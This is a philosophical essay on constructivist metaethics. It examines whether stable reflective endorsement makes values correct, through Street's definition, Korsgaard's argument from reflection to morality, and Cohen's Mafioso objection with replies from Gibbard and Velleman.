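# Constructivist metaethics and whether stable endorsement makes values correct

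## What does it mean to say that reflection makes values correct?

Constructivism is a family of theories in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and other value judgments are about and what, if anything, could make them true. People sometimes examine their values, asking whether a value fits with the other things they care about, whether it rests on a factual mistake, and whether the reasoning behind it holds up. Some values survive this scrutiny and others do not. Most people would say that the scrutiny helps them find out which of their values are right. Constructivists go further and say that surviving it is what makes a value right, and that there is no further fact the value has to match.

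Philosophers usually state constructivism in terms of normative judgments, which are judgments about what there is reason to do, what is good, or what ought to be. "Honesty matters" and "I should visit my sister" are normative judgments, while "my sister lives in Leeds" is not. The main rival of constructivism is realism, the view that some values are correct independently of what anyone thinks or would think on reflection. If realists are right, all of humanity could reflect with perfect care and still end up with a mistaken value. Constructivists deny that this is possible, though they accept that people can be mistaken in many other ways.

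### The Euthyphro question

The dispute has an ancient model in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether they are pious because the gods love them. Walden (2015) points out in *The Euthyphro Dilemma* that the question generalises easily, since one can replace piety with any property, the gods with any group of individuals, and loving with any attitude or activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* contains secular versions about value, wrongness and reasons for action. For instance, we can ask whether we value a friend's loyalty because it is valuable, or whether it is valuable because we value it.

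Few constructivists think that valuing something is enough to make it valuable, since people value some foolish things and some terrible ones. They think instead that a thing's value consists in the fact that we would value it on reflection. Realists think that good reflection detects value that is already there. The two camps could agree about every particular value and still disagree about whether the verdict of reflection explains the value or the value explains the verdict.

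Realists think of reflection as a trial, while constructivists think of it as something closer to a series of fair bets. A jury that deliberates carefully is a good guide to who robbed the shop, but its verdict doesn't determine who did it, so even a flawless trial can convict an innocent person. The political philosopher John Rawls observed that if people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the way the cash ends up is fair, whatever way that is. Nobody can complain that the money went to the wrong gambler, because only the procedure determines who should have it. Rawls called this pure procedural justice, and Southwood's *Constructivism About Reasons* uses it to convey the standard picture of constructivism.

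A realist can grant that some reasons come from our choices. If I promise to help you move house, I have a reason to turn up that I would not otherwise have had. But a realist will add that the general reason to keep promises never depended on anyone's choosing or accepting it. On the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau's formulation of realism, the basic moral standards do not owe their truth to "ratification from within any actual or hypothetical perspective". Because this includes hypothetical perspectives, even the approval of a perfectly reflective person could not be the source of moral truth.

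The Euthyphro question sorts theories only roughly. A simple subjectivist, who thinks that whatever you desire is good for you, gives the same answer as the constructivist. Quasi-realists such as Simon Blackburn give the same answer as the realist, although they reject the realist's account of what moral language does. Constructivists therefore need a narrower definition, but they have not settled on one. Southwood reports that even specialists remain uncertain what the view is supposed to be.

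### Rawls and the name

The idea is older than the term "constructivism". Southwood finds one version in a speech by Glaucon in Plato's *Republic*, and later ones in Thomas Hobbes and Immanuel Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), the term entered moral theory with Rawls's Dewey Lectures of 1980. The published version, *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (Rawls 1980), aims to examine "the notion of a constructivist moral conception" and uses the theory of justice from Rawls's earlier book as its example.

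In that theory, principles of justice are whatever principles people would agree on in an imagined situation that Rawls called the original position. The parties are free and equal citizens who must agree on terms for living together, but they don't know who they are or what they most deeply care about. Because a party might turn out to be rich or poor, devout or atheist, she cannot tilt the terms in her own favour. In 1980 Rawls added that the parties construct the principles rather than discover an order of justice that already existed. Apart from the procedure of constructing the principles, he wrote, "there are no moral facts".

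Rawls's purpose was political. Citizens who each claim to see the moral truth can do little more than accuse one another of blindness, and he wanted a kind of objectivity that could get them past this. He preferred to describe his principles as the most reasonable ones "for us" rather than as true, so the lectures are an awkward founding text for a theory of moral truth. Jezzi (2016), in *Rawls on Kantian Constructivism*, argues that they nonetheless involve such a theory, on which moral truths depend on what suitably placed people would agree to, but he offers this as a reconstruction and not as what Rawls intended. In later work Rawls kept his theory of justice neutral on such questions. Other philosophers turned constructivism into a claim about normative judgments in general.

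### Restricted and thoroughgoing constructivism

Rawls's construction covers only justice. T. M. Scanlon's covers right and wrong, and holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Sharon Street, the philosopher who has done most to develop constructivism as a metaethical theory, classes both as restricted constructivism, because each explains one class of normative truths by taking others for granted. Scanlon's test, for example, presupposes that people have reasons for rejecting some principles, and a reason to live with others on terms they could not reasonably reject. A restricted constructivist can give any account of where these reasons come from, including a realist one. Scanlon himself denies that truths about reasons are constructed.

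A thoroughgoing constructivist gives a constructivist account of all reasons. The two leading examples are Street and the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Neither can start from a set of approved reasons, because those are what the theory has to explain. They can appeal only to formal considerations, namely whether a person's judgments are consistent and what follows from those judgments combined with the facts.

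The seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) argues against treating thoroughgoing constructivism as the restricted kind taken to its limit. In restricted constructivism, the judgments that do the testing must themselves be correct, which is why passing their test counts for something. In thoroughgoing constructivism, they are just the judgments the person happens to make, correct or not, so the process has to make values correct without assuming that any of those judgments are. The questions about corrupt or manipulated values are most serious for thoroughgoing constructivism, because a restricted constructivist can always appeal to reasons from outside the construction.

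### Street's definition

Street's 2008 paper "Constructivism about Reasons" gives a definition broad enough to cover both kinds, and Greif (2025) quotes it in full in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*. On this definition, the normative judgments in a set are correct if and only if they "withstand some (specified) procedure of scrutiny" carried out "from the standpoint of some (specified) set of further normative judgments".

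The judgments under test may be narrow in scope, such as judgments about justice, or may include everything a person thinks she has reason to do. A constructivist has to specify the procedure for testing them. The testing proceeds from a standpoint made up of other normative judgments, so people test values against other values and never step outside all of them at once. The phrase "a question of" expresses the constructivist thesis that a judgment's correctness consists in surviving the test, so survival is not merely a sign that the judgment is correct.

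In Street's account of the thoroughgoing version, a consideration is a reason for you to do something if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of your other judgments about reasons. This is your practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who values things and must decide what to do. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), Street came to think that this standpoint defines constructivism better than the procedure does.

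A small case shows what the scrutiny involves. Greif imagines a man, Joe, who judges that he absolutely must be home before midnight, knows that the last train is the only way to manage it, and judges that he has no reason at all to catch it. Street holds that someone who thought all this at once, with full awareness, would not be making a normative judgment at all, just as someone without children is not a parent. On this view, taking the necessary means to your ends is a constitutive norm of valuing, which is a standard you must meet to count as valuing. Street hopes to derive all the rules of scrutiny this way, so that she can state them without assuming any values.

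The test applies whether or not anyone carries it out. In one of Street's examples, a creature that values only its survival finds a plant that it doesn't know is poisonous. The creature has a reason not to eat the plant, because its one value implies this given the facts. So on this theory people can be wrong about their reasons, and Street thinks they often are. If the creature had valued its own death instead, it would have had a reason to eat the plant, and the theory would give no grounds for calling that value mistaken. Humean constructivists, including Street, accept that reasons depend in this way on starting points, the values a person already holds when reflection begins. Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard think that full reflection would lead any valuing agent to morality.

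### Four things that are easy to confuse

"She endorses this value on reflection" can mean several things, and arguments about constructivism go astray when they slide from one to another. A person may

- endorse a value now, in the sense that she has given it some scrutiny and stands by it;
- endorse it stably, so that her endorsement lasts over time and through the further reflection that she actually does;
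- be such that she *would* endorse it after ideal reflection, with all the relevant facts in view and her values in order;
- hold a value that is correct.

Suppose a father thinks he ought to make his daughter practise the violin for two hours every day. One Sunday he thinks it over, remembers his own regret at giving up music, and endorses the rule. By Thursday, after three evenings of tears, he has dropped it, so his endorsement was not stable.

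Suppose instead that he keeps the rule for ten years. Every autumn he reconsiders it, argues it through with his wife, and reaches the same conclusion. But his daughter is hiding from him that the practice injures her wrist, and he cares far more about her health than about music. If he knew, he would end the practice at once. His endorsement is stable, but he would not endorse the rule after ideal reflection. On Street's theory, he already has a reason to give it up, although he has never thought so.

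Suppose instead that there is no injury or hidden fact. The father ranks musical excellence above his daughter's happiness, and neither new information nor resolving an inconsistency in his thinking would change that. He would keep the rule after ideal reflection, at least on a Humean understanding of it. A realist can still say he is wrong, because a child's happiness matters more than her bowing whether or not her father could ever see it. So even ideal endorsement doesn't guarantee correctness, unless a theory connects the two.

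Thoroughgoing constructivists link correctness only to what a person would endorse under ideal reflection. Street's definition does not imply that a value is correct because someone endorses it today or has endorsed it for ten years. A long record of actual reflection is at most evidence of how ideal reflection would turn out, and it is only as good as the facts the person had and the questions he thought to ask. Inferring correctness from lasting endorsement would therefore take an empirical step, from what people go on endorsing to what they would endorse under ideal conditions, and a philosophical step from there to what is correct.

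The philosophical step from ideal endorsement to correctness needs its own defence. Suppose I judge that *you* have conclusive reason to get to Rome, and a plane is the only way to get there. Then by my lights you have a reason to board a plane. But you may have no such reason, because I may be wrong about what you should do. *Applications in Metaethics* gives this argument in general form and concludes that being correct by someone's lights does not conceptually entail being correct. The step seems easier, and perhaps is, when the judgement and the reasons are both your own, but taking it still means accepting a substantive view about what reasons depend on. Street disagrees, since she thinks she relies only on intuitions about what does and does not count as valuing. The objection does not refute constructivism, but it does mean that constructivists have to argue for the link between ideal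 endorsement and correctness, and cannot present it as what the words mean.

### Why people want the link

One attraction of constructivism is that it doesn't require mysterious facts. In the 1970s, J. L. Mackie complained that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and that we would need some equally strange faculty to detect them. Constructivism requires only people, their judgments, and what follows from those judgments. Street has added an argument from evolution. Natural selection shaped our basic evaluative tendencies, and if moral truth were wholly independent of those tendencies, it would be an unlikely coincidence for them to have led us to it. This problem doesn't arise if moral truth depends on our values. Other opponents of realism make similar complaints, so these arguments alone don't favour constructivism over other anti-realist views.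 But Mackie concluded that all moral claims are false, whereas constructivists hold that some are true.

Constructivism's other attraction is its built-in link to motivation. If it were simply a fact about the universe that deception is wrong, why should that fact have any hold on me? Korsgaard insists that this question is about authority as well as psychology, since even someone moved by the fact could ask why it ought to move him. A constructivist can reply that my reasons grow out of things I already care about. But the more tightly a theory ties a person's reasons to his own standpoint, the fewer grounds it provides for criticizing someone whose standpoint is rotten.

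Greif remarks that Street's theory places no conditions on the values that go into the procedure; reflection starts from whatever we already value. Her definition includes the judgments under test, the scrutiny and the standpoint, but not how the person came to have that standpoint. Perhaps the second father ranks music above happiness because a teacher drilled it into him when he was six. People who have never had much may learn to want little. Subjects may revere a ruler whose schools taught them to, and a population may get many of its values from its dealings with AI systems. Any of these people might calmly stand by their values for life, through all the reflection they ever do. The question is whether the causal history of such an endorsement can disqualify it, and whether a constructivist is entitled to say so, since calling some histories bad seems to require a standard from outside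 the endorsement.

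## How does Korsgaard argue from reflection to morality?

In *The Sources of Normativity*, the best-known statement of Kantian constructivism, Korsgaard (1992) argues that reflection commits everybody to morality. If she is right, a constructivist can criticize people with rotten values as wrong by their own standards, without looking into how they acquired those values. She delivered the text as the Tanner Lectures at Cambridge, and a longer version appeared in 1996 with replies from four other philosophers.

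### Why she thinks realism doesn't help

Morality sometimes requires people to do very hard things, such as giving up their lives, and they may wonder why they should. Korsgaard calls this the normative question. She thinks an explanation of how people came to have moral beliefs cannot answer it. Suppose politicians invented virtue to keep the public in line, as the satirist Bernard Mandeville ironically claimed. This might explain very well why people keep their promises, but someone who believed it would hardly go on making sacrifices for virtue. The person who asks the normative question wants a justification that her commitment to morality can survive.

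Realists justify morality by appealing to moral facts. Korsgaard replies by distinguishing two kinds of realism. Procedural realism holds that moral questions have right and wrong answers because there are correct procedures for answering them. Substantive realism, the realist's side of the Euthyphro question, holds that those procedures are correct because they track independent moral truths. Korsgaard accepts only procedural realism, which commits her to little more than the claim that people can get their reasons wrong.

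Korsgaard wants to derive morality in the same way she derives the rule that you should take the means to your ends. Few people think this rule requires a special kind of fact. Street derives it from what valuing is. Korsgaard follows Kant in deriving it from what willing is, because willing an end, unlike merely wishing for it, already involves setting yourself to use the available means.

Korsgaard objects that substantive realism doesn't help someone who doubts morality. If morality requires you to die rather than do a certain thing, and you ask whether you really must, the realist can say that it is true that you must. He can also explain again why the act is wrong, but that would only help someone who doubted whether morality forbids the act, and you doubt whether morality has any claim on you. According to Korsgaard, people believe in objective values because they are already confident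 that they have obligations, so the belief can't restore that confidence once they have lost it.

I don't think this refutes realism. A realist can say that a true answer may fail to move a person in a crisis, and that every justification has to stop somewhere. But the complaint sets a standard for Korsgaard's own theory, which has to end its justification at something the doubter cannot sensibly question.

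### The steps of the argument

1. **A reflective mind can question its impulses.** Korsgaard thinks that other animals attend only to the world, so their desires move them directly. People can also attend to the desire and wonder, "Is this desire really a reason to act?" She imagines a lawyer whose dead client left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, and she is tempted to destroy it. The thought disgusts her, but she can ask whether her disgust is a good reason to refrain. She can then ask the same about her wish to do something useful with the money.

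2. **A reflective mind needs reasons.** As long as the lawyer keeps reflecting, she can't act until something settles the matter. Korsgaard uses "reason" for a consideration that succeeds in settling it. If the will is free, nothing outside it can impose the answer, so the lawyer must act on a principle that she gives herself. Kant's categorical imperative, in Korsgaard's reading, says only that she must choose a principle she can will as a law. It leaves open whom the law has to cover. Someone who treats every passing desire as a reason has a law of a kind, and so does an egoist whose law covers only his own interests.

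3. **Reasons come from practical identities.** A practical identity is "a description under which you value yourself", such as being a mother, a doctor, a Catholic or somebody's friend. Such descriptions determine which law you live by. We can say that a psychiatrist doesn't betray her patients' secrets, without adding that she ought not to, because the obligation belongs to the role. Obligations come from what an identity forbids. Where the identity is fundamental, violating it means no longer being able to value yourself, which Korsgaard thinks is as bad as death or worse.

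4. **These identities matter only because we need some identity in order to act.** Most practical identities are contingent. A knight may locate himself in his reputation and a monk in his soul, and either might have been someone else. Suppose a communitarian, a critic of liberalism, argues that people need ties to particular communities. He isn't appealing to any tie of his own, because he is saying something about what human beings need. So he already treats being a human with such needs as a source of reasons. Korsgaard extends the point to every particular identity, since a human being can't act without reasons and can't have reasons without some conception of who she is.

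5. **So we must value our own humanity.** "Humanity" here means being an animal that needs a normative conception of itself. You can stop being a doctor or a Catholic, but you can't stop being this. If you decided that it didn't matter whether such animals live up to their identities, then none of your particular identities would matter either, and you would have no reason to do anything.

6. **So we must value humanity in others.** If my humanity makes my ends worth pursuing, yours seems to do the same for your ends. Korsgaard doesn't think that consistency alone gets us this far, and she adds an argument that reasons are public.

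Thomas Nagel, one of the four commentators, questioned even the first step of the argument. In *Universality and the Reflective Self* (1996), he asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it could just watch what the unreflective self does. He also asks why its decisions must rest on reasons, which bring in something general or law-like. Korsgaard answers the second question by arguing that a person who follows whatever desire is strongest has, in effect, adopted the principle that the strongest desire is a reason. This seems right to me, but if even this person has a principle, then needing one does little to establish morality, and the argument has to rest almost entirely on valuing humanity.

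### Must the source of value be valuable?

Korsgaard takes the step to valuing humanity from Kant. Kant thought that things are important to us because we care about them, so in treating them as important we also treat ourselves as important. Several critics object that a thing can be the condition of all value without having value itself. For example, jokes are funny only because people have a sense of humour, but a sense of humour isn't funny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this objection the "regress on conditions".

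Korsgaard can say that authority differs from funniness. If I obey a captain only because the king appointed him, and I come to think that the king has no authority, I can't keep treating the captain's orders as binding. Similarly, if my reasons to be a good doctor rest on my need for some identity, and I decide that this need doesn't matter, I lose those reasons. So she needs only the claim that I have to respect the source to which I trace a reason's authority, not the general principle that conditions of value are always valuable.

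But our need for an identity may not be what gives our reasons their authority. Suppose a mother jumps into a river to save her son. If you asked her why, she would say that he was drowning, not that being a mother is an identity she needs in order to act. Her need for an identity may help to explain how she came to care about her son, but it doesn't follow that it justifies her jumping in. Korsgaard herself relies on this difference between explaining a commitment and justifying it when she discusses Mandeville.

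Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, attributes a similar criticism to Andrea Sangiovanni, who separates our grounds for valuing something from a theory of what valuing it commits us to. Erkan also discusses Paul Guyer's objection about where the justification stops. If Korsgaard says that I must value humanity in order to be a rational agent, Guyer asks why I should care about being one. She could answer that agency, rationality or avoiding contradiction is objectively valuable, but each answer takes an objective value as basic, as realists do. Erkan thinks Korsgaard's view can survive such objections if she gives her conception of autonomy a little more content and makes it depend partly on relations to other people, though I would add that this gives a sceptic more to reject.

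### Why be an agent?

In later work, Korsgaard answers the regress objection by appealing to constitutive norms, as Street does for the rules of scrutiny. A house is for sheltering people, so a builder who asks why houses should keep the rain out has misunderstood what he is building. Korsgaard thinks action has such standards too. An agent has to bring things about, so she must take the means to her ends. She also has to be the one who brings them about, and Korsgaard argues that this requires following the categorical imperative. These standards need no further value to support them, because anyone who acts is already trying to meet them.

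If following the categorical imperative is part of what acting is, it is hard to see how anyone could act wrongly. Korsgaard replies that a wrongdoer is trying to follow it but doing so badly. The result is a defective action, much as a house with a leaking roof is a defective house.

The best-known objection comes from Enoch (2006), in *Agency, Shmagency*. You can't play chess without following its rules, but this gives you a reason to follow them only if you have a reason to play chess rather than a similar game with different rules. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aims Korsgaard says agents must have. If told that he isn't really acting, the shmagent can answer that he is happy with what he does. To show that he is missing something, Korsgaard would need a reason to be an agent. Since that would be a normative claim, the nature of agency would not be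 the source of all normativity.

Defenders such as David Velleman reply that we can't quit agency as we can quit chess, because whatever we do instead is still acting. Only an agent can even ask whether there is a reason to be one. Enoch answers that being unable to stop an activity doesn't give anyone a reason to do it well. A prisoner whose guards forced him to play chess all day would not have a reason to win just because he couldn't stop.

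Two more recent papers argue that both sides have misdescribed the dispute. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Matthew Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), argues that both sides are wrong about where agency's constitutive norm gets its authority. Paakkunainen's point seems good to me, since a parent has reasons to feed her children whether or not she had any reason to become a parent. But it shows only that agency *could* ground reasons, and Korsgaard still has to show that it grounds moral ones.

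I think the inescapability reply works only for a very thin notion of agency. Everyone has to act on some consideration, but the egoist and the wanton do that too, and by Korsgaard's own account they have laws of their own. If we add that agents must value humanity, morality follows, but then the egoist can say that he is a "shmagent", who acts without valuing humanity, and ask what he is missing. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, reports something like a consensus that nothing substantive follows from a conception of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial. He adds that critics misread Korsgaard when they assume she wants objective morality without strange metaphysics. He thinks she mainly wants to explain why moral reasons have a grip on us. This reading makes her theory more attractive, but it doesn't show how morality follows from the thin notion of agency.

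### From my humanity to yours

If I must value my own humanity, consistency requires me to admit that you must value yours. But I can admit this and still think that your ends give reasons only to you and mine only to me. Two bidders at an auction each know why the other wants the painting, but neither has a reason to let the other win. Korsgaard concedes that consistency allows this. She adds that even if consistency did force me to respect you, it would do so in the wrong way, because I would owe the respect to myself and not to you.

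Her alternative relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. Suppose a man says "S" whenever he has a certain sensation, which he can't describe to anyone in any other way. If "S" just means whatever makes him feel like saying "S", he can never use it wrongly, and so it doesn't mean anything. Meaning requires a rule that someone could break. Korsgaard thinks that reasons also require such a rule, so "it takes two to make a reason", someone to lay down the rule and someone to obey or disobey it.

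However, when she applies this to a single person, the two are the thinking self, which commands, and the acting self, which obeys, and both are in one head. She has shown only that any reason I have must be possible in principle to communicate, and an egoist can accept this. He can explain to everyone exactly why he wants their money. They will understand him perfectly, but it won't follow that they have a reason to hand it over.

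Korsgaard also appeals to how people treat one another. If I call your name in the street and you walk on, you are ignoring me, and you will probably feel that you owe me an excuse. If you are tormenting me, I can say, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" You realize that you would resent it as well as dislike it, so you would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop. You can't then exempt yourself from the same obligation unless you think of yourself as something other than one person among others. She believes that when you hear my words as words, you already recognize that each of us is someone.

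These examples show how hard it is to shut other people out. But a torturer can recognize his victim as a person, and understand him very well, without taking his pain as a reason to stop. In a footnote, Korsgaard says more precisely that other people's needs and demands present us with incentives, which are candidates for being reasons, just as our own desires are. We can consider a candidate and reject it. If language guarantees only that we consider other people's needs and demands, the torturer has to notice the screams, but he can still decide that they don't count.

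Samuel raises a different worry, which he calls social alienation, about this part of the theory. If I promise myself to smile at strangers and then scowl at one, I have broken a promise that concerned him, but I haven't wronged him. If I hit him, I would wrong him, and he would have a complaint against me. Samuel doubts that a theory that begins from each agent's relation to herself can explain this difference. He doesn't claim to have proved that Korsgaard's can't, but he proposes starting instead from the idea, found in the German philosophers Fichte and Hegel, that being an agent at all requires actual relations in which people recognize one another as agents. Other people are then part of the agent's standpoint from the beginning, so no further argument is needed to bring them in.

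Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, also begins with a plurality of people. On the *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s account, these are limited, interdependent agents who have to reason with one another when neither instinct nor providence coordinates them. They can use only principles that all of them could follow. A principle of deceiving, coercing or injuring people fails this test, because acting on it destroys the agency of some of those who would have to adopt it. O'Neill doesn't need Korsgaard's claim that valuing anything commits a person to valuing humanity, so the regress objection doesn't apply to her argument. But it is weak against someone who doesn't want to reason with his victims and is content to overpower them.

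Samuel's proposal avoids this problem only if recognition brings moral demands with it. He doubts that one can replace Korsgaard's conception of agency with a social one and then derive morality as she does. He thinks it more promising to see mutual recognition as taking shape in concrete forms of social life. But some societies recognize masters more fully than servants, and people raised in them may endorse the arrangement. A constructivist who follows Samuel needs some way to say that recognition has gone wrong in such societies.

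### If the argument succeeds

If Korsgaard is right, anyone who endorses immoral values is mistaken by his own standards. Because he values something, he is committed to valuing humanity, and his immoral values conflict with that commitment. He may endorse them all his life without discovering the conflict, perhaps because he reflects badly or doesn't know enough, but his endorsement would not survive complete reflection. This would apply to a Mafioso at peace with his code and to Street's imagined villains. Street takes the villains' values to be perfectly coherent because she rejects the step from valuing something to valuing humanity.

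How people came to such an endorsement would then matter much less. Suppose a regime's schools teach children that a minority is worthless, and the children grow up to endorse this calmly. Korsgaard could say they are wrong without criticizing the schools, although the schooling might explain why they never notice their mistake.

But the argument wouldn't settle every case of this kind. Korsgaard says she is showing where obligation comes from, and she leaves the question of which obligations we have for later. She also denies that moral obligations always override those that come from more particular identities. The father who ranks his daughter's music above her happiness may respect her humanity, as he understands it, and a woman whose upbringing taught her to want very little for herself may respect everyone's humanity. The argument from humanity doesn't obviously count against either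 of them, so if something is wrong with their endorsements, a constructivist will need another way to explain it.

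## Does the reflective endorsement test license the Mafioso?

An impulse passes the reflective endorsement test if you still endorse it after reflecting on it. Korsgaard holds that the test is morality itself, as well as a way of justifying it. In his commentary in *The Sources of Normativity*, G. A. Cohen pointed out that a gangster's impulses might pass.

Cohen's Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour. He is loyal to his gang and ruthless to everyone else. He sometimes feels an urge to forgive somebody but resists it, much as a tired nurse resists the urge to go home early. He has thought about what sort of man he is, and he endorses it.

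### Cohen's objection

On Korsgaard's account, obligations come from what a person's practical identities forbid, and the Mafioso values himself as a Mafioso. If a shopkeeper informs on the gang, this identity forbids letting him live, so the Mafioso is obligated to kill him.

Cohen presents this conclusion as an objection to Korsgaard. Any theory can allow that the Mafioso feels obliged, but Korsgaard's seems to imply that he is obliged, because he endorses his identity in the same way a doctor endorses hers. If Korsgaard denies that his endorsement creates an obligation, she has to say what the doctor's endorsement has that his lacks. That feature will then be part of what obliges the doctor, so endorsement alone won't be enough to oblige her.

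Cohen also thought that a law you make for yourself binds too weakly. Velleman's *Willing the Law* quotes his remark that "There's not much 'must' in a 'must' that you can readily get rid of." Korsgaard answered that a law binds you until you change it, and that you can't change it without a reason, because someone who changed his mind with every new impulse wouldn't have a mind at all. But this answer makes the Mafioso a harder case for her, because he can't drop his commitments on a whim either.

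Another objection is to Korsgaard's claim that an obligation is always a reaction to the threat of losing your identity. Cohen called this a huge exaggeration, in a passage that the blogger Downing quotes. He said that if he gave nothing to distant people who are dying, he wouldn't feel very good about it, but he would still be himself in every sense that matters. So someone can fail to meet a demanding moral obligation without any threat to his identity. He can also face a large threat to it when he has no such obligation. The Mafioso, for example, might feel that he had lost himself if he spared the shopkeeper.

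### What Korsgaard concedes

In *Reply*, Korsgaard (1996) considers saying that the Mafioso has only a sense of obligation and no real obligation. She grants that this would be tidy and save her trouble from critics, but she rejects it as too easy. "There is a sense in which these obligations are real", she writes, meaning that they have normative as well as psychological force. Her reason is that endorsement "does the normative work". She connects this with Cohen's own point that a law you make for yourself binds you until you make another.

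Korsgaard then argues that the Mafioso has a way out. If he asked why it matters that he should be strong and honourable even when he is tempted not to be, she says, he would find that it matters only because his own humanity does. If her other arguments succeed, this commits him to valuing humanity in general, and so to giving up his role. She thinks the rest of us should try to bring him to the point where he can no longer see his way to living like that, rather than encourage him to stick to his code.

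Korsgaard doesn't say that the Mafioso ought, all things considered, to kill the shopkeeper. She also doesn't say that he is already free of the Mafia's code because he would reject it if he thought harder.

The two parts of this reply are hard to reconcile. If endorsement is what gives a value authority, then the Mafioso's code has authority over him because he has endorsed it, while the value of humanity in general apparently doesn't, because he hasn't endorsed that. But if his unnoticed commitment to humanity already has authority over him, then something other than his actual endorsement can give a value authority, and it is less clear why endorsing the code should have given it any.

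Lawyers face a similar puzzle when an unconstitutional statute goes unchallenged for thirty years. They can say that it was never law, or that it was law until a court struck it down. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, thinks Korsgaard can't settle this kind of question because she can't adequately justify the critical resources people use to sort through their identities. He describes her account as "riven between rigorism and voluntarism". In the Mafioso's case, rigorism would mean that morality binds him whatever he has willed, and voluntarism would mean that his will determines what binds him.

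Korsgaard says that the Mafioso's obligation to be a good person is deeper than his obligation to his code. Both obligations could then be real, with the deeper one taking precedence because the code gets its authority from his humanity. This position is consistent if her argument about humanity works. But it still implies that he would violate a genuine obligation to the gang if he put down his gun and let the shopkeeper run, which many people will find hard to believe.

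### Has he reflected enough?

Some defenders of Korsgaard think she conceded too much. In *Deep Reflection*, Mitchell-Yellin (2016) argues that Cohen overlooks the way inadequate reflection explains immoral action. On his reading, moral obligations are inescapable and overriding, and immorality is always irrational.

The Mafioso is then like an accountant who has checked and signed a total but missed a page of receipts. He stands by the total, but it is wrong by the very standard he was trying to meet. The Mafioso asks what a man of honour would do, but never asks why it matters to be one. Kantians have long said something similar about people who don't care about morality, arguing that they have the same moral reasons as everyone else but are irrationally insensitive to them. Velleman traces this response to a 1986 paper by Korsgaard.

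This defence fits her claim that further thought would lead the Mafioso to quit. It fits less well with her claim that his obligations are real, since nobody would say that the accountant's wrong total was correct before he found the missing page. The defence also works only if the Mafioso has overlooked something that further thought would reveal. Perhaps he could ask why honour matters, pursue the question as far as it goes, and still endorse his code.

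### Gibbard's warrior

In his 1999 review of *The Sources of Normativity*, Allan Gibbard gave a reason to think that he could. Brown (2013) sets out Gibbard's argument in *Reasons and Reflective Endorsement in Christine Korsgaard's The Sources of Normativity*. Gibbard takes Korsgaard to be reasoning that if you value one thing, and it entails another, you must value the other too. But an ascetic who values resisting the cravings of the flesh has to have cravings to resist, and it seems odd to conclude that he must value having them.

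Gibbard's other example is closer to the Mafioso. Someone might value making whatever choices he makes in a way that befits a brave Achaean, a Greek warrior in Homer. This commits him to choosing bravely if he chooses at all, but not to valuing being a creature who makes reflective choices, which is what Korsgaard means by humanity. A Mafioso who values his honour in this conditional way could trace his code back to its source without finding anything that he has to value in other people.

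Brown isn't persuaded by the example of the ascetic, and thinks that an ascetic who values resistance must also value having something to resist. That seems to depend on the ascetic. Suppose he wakes up one morning with no cravings. If he is relieved, he valued resistance only as a way of coping with cravings. If he feels that his life has lost its point, he valued the struggle, cravings included. The Mafioso could be either kind of man. Korsgaard needs every valuer to be like the disappointed ascetic, and it isn't obvious that consistency requires this. For example, a warrior who would rather die than act dishonourably doesn't seem to value continuing to make choices more than he values his code.

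Gibbard agrees that someone who acts on reflection needs a rationale that fits some general and consistent principle, but he thinks that such a person identifies with the principle only "in a very thin sense", as a law for him to follow. Brown replies that Korsgaard calls a principle good when it has the right form, and that this makes acting on it permissible but not obligatory. The reply is fair as a reading of Korsgaard, but it means that consistency establishes less. The Mafioso's code, applied evenly to every man of honour, might be consistent. To exclude it, Korsgaard has to show that it conflicts with something he can't give up.

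### Velleman's concession

Velleman accepts that there is such a conflict, but thinks it bears on the Mafioso's character and not directly on what he does tonight. He calls the resulting view concessive Kantianism and argues that Korsgaard's reply may imply it, though he doesn't claim that she would agree.

Velleman introduces the idea with an example from Bernard Williams. A man treats his wife badly, and when told that he has a reason to be nicer to her, he answers that he doesn't care. Velleman is willing to grant that the man may have no such reason. But the man stays married, so something in his life presumably gives him reason to be married to a woman he treats as a stranger or an enemy. His projects conflict, which is a problem for him as an agent, whatever those projects are. So he may be an irrational man even if each unkind act is rational given his reasons.

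On this view, the Mafioso has genuine reasons to murder. He doesn't choose his desire to kill the informer, he endorses it because of his identity, and he can't change the desire or the identity on the spot. His humanity gives him a reason to become someone who no longer has such reasons, but that takes time.

Velleman thinks Kant's theory avoided this result. For Kant, everyone who acts also wills a general principle of acting that way. Willing a principle of killing involves a contradiction, and this blocks each killing. But Korsgaard's Mafioso may have adopted his principle twenty years ago. If he doesn't have to adopt it again when he pulls the trigger, the contradiction no longer blocks the act. Velleman still assumes the murder is wrong. Morality requires the Mafioso to act only on reasons he could rationally have, but it may be rational on a particular evening for him to act on the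 reasons he does have.

A passage that Velleman quotes from Korsgaard counts against his reading of her. She says that to regard my present action as an act of my will, I must claim that my reason for it would also be valid on other occasions. This suggests that the Mafioso commits himself to a principle of killing each time he kills, so any conflict with his humanity also arises each time. Mitchell-Yellin also thinks that Velleman misreads Korsgaard, by conflating his own view of agency with her theory of practical identity.

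If Velleman is right, Korsgaard's view has a very unwelcome consequence. When the Mafioso, with his gun drawn, puts her normative question and asks why he should spare the shopkeeper, the concessive Kantian has to tell him that on balance his reasons may favour shooting, although he should have become a different man. Even this reply depends on the argument that Gibbard attacked. The unkind husband has two ordinary projects that conflict, but the Mafioso's projects may not conflict at all. If he also has no underlying commitment to humanity in general, there is no conflict in him to criticize.

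### Endorsing a self and having one

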